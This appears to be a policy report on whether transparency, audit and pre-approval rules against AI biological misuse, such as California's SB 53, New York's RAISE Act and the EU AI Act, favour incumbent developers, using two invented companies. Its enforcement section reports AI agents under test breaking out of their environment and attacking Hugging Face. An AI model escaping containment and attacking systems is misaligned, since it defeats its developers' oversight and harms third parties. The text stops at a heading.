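# Transparency rules and pre-approval rules for AI biological misuse as barriers to entry

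## Biological misuse rules and the claim that they protect established companies

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence is the use of an AI model to help make or release a biological weapon. Laws against it mostly apply to the companies that build the largest general-purpose models. A leading American example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It mainly requires developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. This is a transparency rule, which requires developers to disclose certain information but lets them release a model without permission. An audit rule also requires developers to have an outside party check their work. Other proposals would give a government blocking power, which lets it stop a release that would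 otherwise go ahead. The strictest kind is a pre-approval rule, most familiar as licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it.

Biological misuse rules all face the objection that they protect companies already selling frontier models (incumbents) from companies trying to enter the market (entrants). This may be true of some rules and not others, so the objection has to be assessed separately for each rule.

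### Why lawmakers single out biological weapons

AI rules single out biological misuse mainly because a small group with a contagious agent could kill far more people than it could with most other weapons, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic, the AI developer he heads, saw in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day produce biological weapons able to threaten millions of people. He lists biological weapons among four risks that he thinks justify mandatory testing, along with cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. Legislators have focused on much the same risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine sets of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 and found biological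 risk in every American bill, grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current bills define a catastrophe by a number of deaths, with a threshold between 50 and 100, or by more than $1 billion in damage, and an epidemic could easily exceed both.

A biological evaluation measures how much a model helps someone with work relevant to biological weapons. A programmer can test attack code by running it on a spare machine, but nobody can responsibly try out a model's advice on a dangerous pathogen. At best, evaluators can use harmless stand-ins. The developer therefore needs specialist biologists who know the laboratory work well enough to write the questions and to tell a sound answer from one that only reads well, which makes the tests expensive for a company that employs none. Some results also have to stay with the developer, the government or an outside evaluator, because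 a full record of the questions and the answers that worked would help the people the rule is meant to stop. As a result, a rejected developer may never learn exactly why it failed.

### The incumbent-protection argument

Critics argue that a safety rule can protect an established company even when the danger is real and everyone involved is sincere. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* calls such rules "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". Compliance costs a large incumbent and a small rival similar amounts, so it takes a larger share of the rival's revenue. Suppose that compliance costs the incumbent c a year, and that the rule has a probability p of keeping out a rival who would have taken g a year from the incumbent's profit. The incumbent then gains from the rule whenever p × g is greater than c, and has good reason to lobby for it despite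 the added cost.

A public rule also saves an established company the work of watching the market for new rivals. The U.S. delegation's note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005), which describes how American competition agencies treat the subject, quotes a former agency head making this point about firms that rely on a state regime with only a few licences.

Prominent people have made this argument. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he thought was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, argued in a September 2026 post, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, that a few dominant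 companies were asking to set the terms for everyone else, which he called "a cartel by any other name". Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. Two days after Gomez's post, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulations and antitrust exemptions together, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

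Critics have good historical examples of regulation protecting established companies. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a newspaper column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new trunk carrier (a major airline) in 40 years. Gomez cites bond rating. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable ratings for its capital rules, so it designated three rating firms. It never published criteria by which a fourth could qualify, and 25 years later there were still three. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that radio spectrum licences gave their holders economic power, which the holders turned into political power, and that the public duties attached to the licences weakened over time.

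In all three cases, though, a company needed an official's consent to compete on equal terms, so the cases are strong evidence about pre-approval rules but rather weak evidence about a duty to publish a document.

A rule protects established companies only from competitors that must follow it. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro expects foreign developers to face fewer constraints than American ones and users to keep downloading open-weight models (models whose developers release the trained parameters) from abroad. Wheeler made a similar point in 2024 about freely available models. If they are right, g is smaller than it looks, and established American companies pay c while some of their competitors do not.

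### Why the charge falls on "regulation" in general

The CSIS comparison shows that the rules differ a great deal. The most demanding American state bills failed, including California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. More modest bills became law, but even these vary. Legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause after fierce opposition, while Illinois's SB 315 kept its version as a mandatory requirement.

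The critics also object to different things. Sacks made his complaint weeks after California enacted a transparency rule. Castro objects to pre-approval, but would give the federal government more money to test models with developers' cooperation. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, opposes a special AI regulator in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), arguing that companies find new regimes easier to control than old ones, but she wants stronger liability and additional safety laws. Gomez accepts guardrails but disputes who writes them.

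These different complaints are often confused partly because they share a theory, regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the term for the process by which an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislators who are supposed to oversee it. The article quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry", and gives reasons to expect AI to be especially prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It also cautions that Stigler's thesis does not make all regulation futile. But because the thesis describes what usually happens to regulation, it offers little help in distinguishing one statute from another.

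Another reason is that companies ask for several things at once. Amodei backed transparency laws in 2025, and by June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block a release. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress in AI capabilities and acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of regulatory capture. Godoy reports that he also asked that month for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate the slowdown. A critic who responds to Anthropic rather than to a particular bill will end up attacking all of these proposals.

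The word "capture" is also used for both a company's motive for supporting a rule and the rule's effect on competition. A company may support a rule out of sincere concern and still profit from it, or may support one to keep competitors out without succeeding. Lobbying records can help show a company's motive. The effect matters more to people drafting rules, and it depends on what the rule requires each company to do.

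### What counts as a barrier to entry

Economists have long disagreed about what counts as a barrier to entry. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) traces the disagreement to two definitions. In 1956, Joe Bain counted any advantage over potential entrants that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. In 1968, Stigler, who also wrote about capture, defined a barrier more narrowly, as a cost of producing that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear and firms already in it do not. Bain found that large-scale production and heavy capital requirements went together with high profits, and concluded that both were barriers. On Stigler's definition they are not, so long as entrants have equal access to the technology, because the incumbents had to build their plants too.

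Whether an AI rule is a barrier to entry can depend on whether Bain's or Stigler's definition is used. Suppose a law makes every developer run the same biological evaluation, at the same price, on every new model. This could be a barrier under Bain's definition if the burden on small developers let large ones keep their prices high, but not under Stigler's, because every developer bears the same cost. If the law exempted models already on sale, incumbents would avoid a cost that entrants bear, and the exemption would be a barrier under Stigler's definition too. It would matter less than a similar exemption for hospitals, because frontier models go out of date within months and their successors would have to be evaluated.

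A law that copies what the leading companies already do creates a subtler asymmetry. CSIS observes that the state bills that passed were the ones that mirrored industry practice. An incumbent that already has a safety framework needs to spend little more when such a law takes effect, while an entrant has to start from nothing. The incumbent also paid for its framework, but by choice and at a time that suited it.

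Stigler's definition also leaves out time. McAfee and Mialon separate an "economic" barrier, which is Stigler's, from an "antitrust" barrier, a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than immediate, equally costly entry would. American courts have also tended to consider timing. The U.S. delegation to the OECD cites a federal appeals court that counted regulatory requirements among the factors that can stop new rivals from responding in time. It also notes that the merger guidelines then in force generally treated entry as timely only if it came within two years. Two years may span several generations of frontier AI models, so a delay short enough to be ignored in a merger review can still matter a good deal.

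A cost that is too small to keep companies out of a market by itself can still reinforce other barriers to entry. McAfee and Mialon call such a cost "ancillary". Their main example is money that a company cannot recover if it fails. Combined with uncertainty, this cost gives a company reason to wait, and the two together can form a barrier that neither would form alone. McAfee and Mialon discuss uncertainty about the market, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that must pay for training before it learns whether an official will allow the release.

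The most useful definition for judging a statute borrows from both economists and treats a barrier to entry as a cost or obstacle that weighs more on entrants than it does, or once did, on incumbents. This covers identical rules with unequal effects. The U.S. delegation gives the example of state proposals to let only lawyers supervise house sales, which applied to everyone but would have shut out cheaper non-lawyers who did nothing else that called for legal training. C. C. von Weizsäcker, whom McAfee and Mialon also discuss, reserved the word for costs that distort the use of society's resources, so a test that prevents an epidemic might well not count as a barrier under his definition. Here "barrier" describes an effect on competition and leaves open whether the added safety is worth it.

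### Three channels and two invented companies

A rule against biological misuse can burden entrants more than established companies through fixed costs, delay or official discretion. Fixed costs, such as a biologist's salary or an auditor's fee, don't grow with sales, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Delay keeps a finished model off the market while it becomes outdated and the bills continue, which hurts most when a company has one product and little cash. Discretion lets officials decide on grounds that a developer cannot know or test in advance, which favours companies with experienced staff, established contacts and a record that officials already trust. Castro objects to pre-approval on nearly the same grounds: "delays, uncertainty, and compliance costs". A transparency rule that requires no one's permission need not cause much delay, which is reason enough to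 estimate its effects separately from those of a licence.

The estimates here apply to two invented companies, an entrant and an incumbent. The entrant has $200 million in yearly revenue, $360 million in cash, and a net loss of $30 million a month. It has one model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which sells for about 180 days before newer models make it outdated. The incumbent has $20 billion in yearly revenue and several models on sale.

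The incumbent's revenue is 100 times the entrant's, so the same cost takes up 100 times as large a share of the entrant's revenue. The entrant loses $30 million a month, so its cash will last 12 months, or about two model lifetimes. It spends about $560 million a year ($200 million of revenue plus $360 million of losses), nearly three times its revenue, so it survives only as long as investors expect its next model to sell. If something goes wrong with its only model, all of its revenue is at risk, while the incumbent can keep selling its other models. The entrant's revenue is also below the $500 million at which SB 53 treats a company as a large frontier developer and adds heavier duties, so where a threshold is set may matter more to the entrant than the duties it triggers.

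These figures are for a financially fragile hypothetical entrant, and many real entrants would be stronger. McAfee and Mialon point out that most firms can pay large capital costs if entry is profitable. A rich company moving in from another industry could wait out a review that would ruin the hypothetical entrant. A startup that has not yet sold anything would be worse off than either of these companies.

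## What rules based on publishing, reporting and auditing require

The first burden a rule puts on an entrant is the work the company must do before releasing a model. Under SB 53, a small developer has very little to do, and a large one mostly has to write documents. These light requirements were deliberate. After vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group favoured trusting developers to manage their own risks while making them disclose enough for others to check. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislative staff described the bill as an attempt to carry out that report with "a very light-touch approach".

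### What counts as a biological danger

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kind that covers biological misuse is a model giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

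The law then excludes information that is already public. A model's output does not count as creating a catastrophic risk if people can get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. Repeating a textbook's account of how a toxin works therefore falls outside the definition, but working out why one user's experiment failed probably falls inside it, because no book contains that answer. To tell whether the exclusion applies, a developer has to compare the model's help with what a competent person could find in a library or with a search engine, which takes more work than scoring the model's answers alone.

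Because of the condition about other foundation models, an entrant whose model is a year behind the leaders cannot use the exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot or a free open-weight model gives the same help. It could still argue that its model's contribution is too small to be "material", though the statute doesn't specify how to measure that.

### Duties of every frontier developer and of large ones

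A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) counts towards the total. The text is less clear about whether a startup that fine-tunes another company's open-weight model must also count the original developer's computing. If it must, a small firm could become a frontier developer without paying for a large training run. It would help if anyone copying the definition clarified this.

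Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include seven items: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It may not silence or punish employees whose job is to deal with safety incidents for reporting a serious danger, and it must tell them their rights.

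A large frontier developer, one whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it handles ten subjects. These include how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights from theft. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Each transparency report must also summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must also give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

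The committee's staff stressed that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could meet the publication duty with a rather weak biological evaluation. Once it has published a framework, however, failing to comply with it is a violation, so the company partly sets its own legal standard. This slightly disadvantages incumbents that have published detailed commitments, because a newcomer crossing the revenue threshold can write a less demanding framework, with fewer commitments to breach.

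SB 53 also lets developers put the information required for a transparency report in a system card or model card, the document that companies commonly publish to describe a model and its tests, instead of a separate report. Incumbents that already publish long cards gain most from this, but a small developer can do the same, and the seven required items would fit on one page.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This suits biological evaluations, whose details have to stay private, but the law doesn't require developers to show the full version to an auditor or an official.

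SB 53 sets short deadlines for incident reports but requires them only for a narrow set of incidents. A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Biological misuse would most naturally count as a critical safety incident under the category of harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. If a company finds that a customer has used its model to plan an attack, and the police arrest the customer before anyone falls ill, SB 53 probably requires no report. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

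The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company has duties under the chapter but faces no civil penalty under it. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue the smaller company and recover attorney's fees, and the Attorney General might try to sue it under California's general law against unfair business practices.

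### What the Legislature cut and who gained

The committee's analysis lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill in response to opposition. The most important for entrants raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The invented entrant, with $200 million in revenue, would have been a large developer under the old threshold but is not one under the new, so it does not have to write a framework. The higher threshold and a separate cut in penalties together removed its exposure to fines of up to $10 million, or 5% of its revenue.

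The cut that drew the most attention, the removal of an audit requirement, did less for small companies and mainly relieved large ones. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's successive texts, shows that the deleted clause would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. The auditor would then have sent a summary to the Attorney General. The revenue threshold was $500 million, so a new entrant would not have needed an audit unless it grew past that.

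The smaller penalty followed the same pattern. Cutting the maximum for one violation from $10 million to $1 million reduced it from about 2% of revenue to 0.2% for a company just over the $500 million line, and from 0.05% to 0.005% for the hypothetical incumbent with $20 billion. A flat maximum is always a larger share of revenue for the smaller of two companies it covers, so lowering it helped firms that had only just become large, but it also left very little to deter the biggest ones.

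Some amendments added duties for the smallest developers. Earlier versions of the bill placed its duties on "large developers", but the September 2025 version extended incident reporting and the rule against silencing employees to every frontier developer, and required a short transparency report from those with revenue below $500 million. A company with $50 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold apparently went from having no duties to having light ones.

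Legislators also took away the Attorney General's power to change by regulation who the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it. This makes the law more predictable for an entrant planning a training run a year ahead, though that predictability could be temporary. In the statute's findings, the Legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but adds that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

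Two further cuts reduced disclosure. Certain kinds of incident now have to be reported only if they cause harm, and risk assessments of internally used models go to the state confidentially instead of to the public. Neither change saves an entrant much, because such incidents are rare and only large companies must assess the models they use internally.

### SB 53 applied to the invented entrant

Under SB 53, the entrant is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a report containing the seven items before release and report any critical incident afterwards. At all times it must avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, follow the whistleblower rules and keep the original of anything it redacts. It doesn't have to run a biological evaluation, write a framework or hire an outside expert. It can publish the report and release the model on the same day, so the law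 imposes no waiting period on a product with a selling life of 180 days.

Suppose the company's revenue doubles each year, from $200 million in 2026 to $400 million in 2027 and $800 million in 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. SB 53 gives it no further grace period, but its managers would see some months ahead that it was going to cross the threshold.

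Revenue is an imperfect measure of strength. The revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner, counts towards the $500 million threshold. A rich manufacturer or retailer that moves into AI is therefore a large frontier developer from its first model, even if it has never sold any AI. An entrant that sells control of itself to a big company must count that company's revenue, but one that sells only a minority stake without control does not. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales would owe only the light duties, however capable its model. This makes entry easier but leaves a clear gap in protection against biological misuse.

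### New York's and Illinois's additions

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the next two states to legislate copied its main definitions. Both use its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and its description of biological risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill set broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed them in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final law still differs markedly from California's in places.

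The largest departure is a filing duty. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contact people. The most important difference from a licence is that the Act gives the regulator no safety grounds for rejecting a truthful statement. A company that fails to file risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, about $365,000 a year, plus what it owes.

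In the filing, a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must list only holders of 50% or more. A young company with many investors will find this harder than an established publicly traded company will, once it is large enough to have to file.

The cost assessment may matter more. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no equivalent. New York will divide its costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata" shares, but the Act doesn't explain what the shares are proportional to. If they follow revenue, a company with $600 million in revenue will pay a small fraction of what the largest developers pay. If each company pays the same, the fee will be a fixed cost that burdens the newest company in the group most. The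 regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can settle this by rule. It can also consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the law's burden could grow without a new statute.

New York also sets a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. Every frontier developer, including the hypothetical entrant, must report a critical incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. A company that sells nationwide will in practice need a process that meets New York's deadline, even though New York, like California, reserves the main civil penalties for large developers.

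Illinois adopted the 72-hour deadline and the filing and fee duties, and added an audit requirement. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the first state to require an audit. Accounts differ on when New York dropped its own audit clause. MultiState dates the removal to an amendment before the final negotiations, while *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) dates it to after the bill's initial passage.

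The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 2028. For a company that crosses the revenue threshold later, the duty begins 90 days after it first qualifies, which would be around 1 April 2029 for the entrant that doubles its revenue annually. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

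Illinois auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, though the company may insist that they read it on its premises and take no copies. This solves much of the secrecy problem with biological evaluations, because a specialist can examine the tests without the public seeing them. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure requirements, including the duty to follow the company's own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to run a biological evaluation or judge whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible, so a company could pass with a weak framework that it had followed faithfully.

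### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower and has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The invented entrant, which owes California seven items, would therefore have all the Act's duties for the most capable models. It would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It would also have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

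The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. They write a safety framework, as in California, but they also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They generally need independent outside evaluators too, unless they can show that the model is about as safe as a reference model they know in detail. The Code assumes that a company knows its own earlier models that well. This gives incumbents an easier route to the exemption, although an entrant might use a sufficiently open model from another developer.

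Unlike any of the three states, the Commission may evaluate a model itself, under Article 92 of the Act, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one, under Article 93. The Act therefore goes beyond transparency, but it is not a pre-approval rule because it doesn't make companies wait for approval. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is 3% of revenue for the incumbent but more than 7% for the entrant. Companies with models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into line, which helps only incumbents, and helps them less as the models age.

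| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Model duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Threshold for main duties | 10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10^25 operations, any revenue |
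| Filing duty | Summaries of internal-use risk | Those summaries, plus disclosure statement every two years and a share of costs | Those summaries, plus yearly disclosure statement and a share of costs | Notice within two weeks; under the Code, a report on each model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Prompt reporting; the Code sets deadlines by severity |
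| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to restrict a model | None | Filing condition only | Filing condition only | Commission may seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
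| Invented entrant | Light duties | Light duties, faster incident reports | Light duties, faster incident reports | Full duties |

### Enforcement so far

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 has had time to produce public disputes over compliance, and the two best-known concern OpenAI. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that the company had breached the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). In September a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged another breach, having found that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026). No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

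The state's main case against a frontier developer uses a different legal route. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

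California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53's penalty section. The choice is understandable, because SB 53's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, and an attack on computers may cause neither. The category for models that deceive their developer might fit, but it would require proof of materially increased catastrophic risk. The case also shows how much a state can learn by other means, and how slowly. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These allegations are unproven and concern hacking,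 but a state investigating biological misuse would have the same difficulty getting evidence from an unwilling company.

### Whether publication is enough without verification

SB 53 can be criticised as a safety law because it contains no systematic verification. The company chooses its tests, runs them, summarises the results and decides what to redact. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the statute gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a summary. A company that had overestimated its biological safeguards in good faith could still comply fully.

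The reply is that SB 53's first purpose is to generate evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. They say SB 53 leaves companies to design safety practices because they hold most of the expertise, requires them to disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. They concede that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The report's contributors are close to the subject: one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

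The argument about evidence has some force. The Midas Project's complaint depended on OpenAI having made public commitments that an outsider could compare with what it later published. Publication can expose a missing assessment, but it is much less useful for finding a bad one, especially in biology, where companies may properly redact the details that would reveal a poor test. Because of how the law defines incidents, it will also produce little evidence about near misses. It will produce hardly any about the risks of smaller developers' models, because it does not require risk assessments from those developers.

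The claim that verification must disadvantage entrants looks weaker. California's audits would have applied only to large developers, and Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold exempts the hypothetical entrant from audits until its revenue has more than doubled. Keeping the 2030 audits would have given California an independent check on the companies with most of the market, at no immediate cost to the entrant. A company that has just crossed the threshold is a harder case for drafters, because it would need both an auditor and a framework while still earning far less than its rivals.

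## What rules that let a government block or approve a model require

Transparency and audit rules let the company that made a model decide whether to release it. Stricter rules, often all called "licensing", come in four designs that burden an entrant very differently. A government can hold developers to a duty of care and sue those that fall short, require them to give its own testers access before release, keep the power to block a release, or require developers to get its approval before release.

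### Four designs that go by the name of licensing

A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps to prevent some kind of harm. The developer decides which steps are reasonable and when to release the model, so an inactive authority does not delay the release. If something goes wrong, a government lawyer or an injured person must prove in court that the developer did not take reasonable steps. The entrant's main burden is uncertainty, because a judge may not decide what "reasonable" meant until years later.

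An access rule requires the developer to give government testers its model before release. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model is safe, and the testers may not have to decide whether it is. The law's definition of the waiting period matters most. A slow agency can't delay the release if the period ends a fixed number of days after the handover. But if the agency must finish its tests first, a backlog caused by having too few biologists can stop the release.

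Under a rule that lets the government block models, a company can release a model without asking, and the model stays on sale unless an official finds a danger and orders the company to stop. The official usually has to justify the order. How strict the rule is depends largely on whether a disputed order takes effect at once or only after a judge agrees to it.

Under a pre-approval rule, the company has to apply, submit evidence and wait for a decision. It bears the burden of proof, which matters a great deal for biological misuse because nobody can run the decisive experiment and many evaluations give ambiguous results. An ambiguous result would probably keep a model off the market under a pre-approval rule, but leave it on sale if the government only had the power to block it.

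Under a pre-approval rule, a developer normally cannot release a model until the authority approves it, but lawmakers can instead choose default clearance, which allows the release if the authority has not objected by a deadline. American drug law has used both. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer's application took effect after 60 days unless the government intervened. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which stopped it from taking effect. Default clearance protected the public in this case only because she read the file in time and was willing to object. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, and in 1962 Congress replaced automatic clearance with a requirement that the FDA approve each drug.

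| | Duty of care | Access for testers | Blocking power | Pre-approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The developer, by its own judgement | The developer, by handing over the model | The authority | The developer, by applying |
| Who must prove what | The government or a victim proves carelessness | Nobody proves anything before release | The authority shows danger | The developer shows safety |
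| Deadline before release | None | A fixed testing period, if the law sets one | None | The review period, if the law sets one |
| Effect of official silence | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead once the period ends, unless the law requires finished tests | The model stays on sale | No release, unless there is default clearance |

### The 2023 licensing proposals and SB 1047

The best-known proposals for true pre-approval date from 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Their one-page outline left open how long a review could take and what would happen if the reviewers missed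 a deadline. Congress enacted neither proposal.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was in its final form mostly a duty of care with audits, though it was often called a licensing bill. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers had to write a safety protocol, test for "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harm included mass casualties caused by a biological weapon. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but they made that judgement themselves and did not need state approval. For most breaches, the Attorney General could seek penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

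SB 1047 would have been harder on entrants than SB 53 is, because it had no revenue threshold. A startup with one expensive model would have had the same duties as Google, including an annual audit. Newsom's stated objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

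### Bills that require testing before release

Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed a weaker requirement than a licence. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit any system that crosses a computing threshold for testing before putting it on the market. The bill requires only that they take part and sets no pass mark, so it is an access rule. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

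Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has drafted a bill that combines two of the designs. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would put a duty of care on chatbot developers and require certain developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing and oversight, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

A Democratic bill would give government testers 45 days of access to a model before its release. Whether this is an access rule or a pre-approval rule depends on what happens after the 45 days. If the company may then release the model whatever the testers have found, the bill is an access rule that causes a known delay. If the company must wait for the testers' agreement, it is a pre-approval rule, and 45 days is only the minimum wait.

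### The FRONTIER Act

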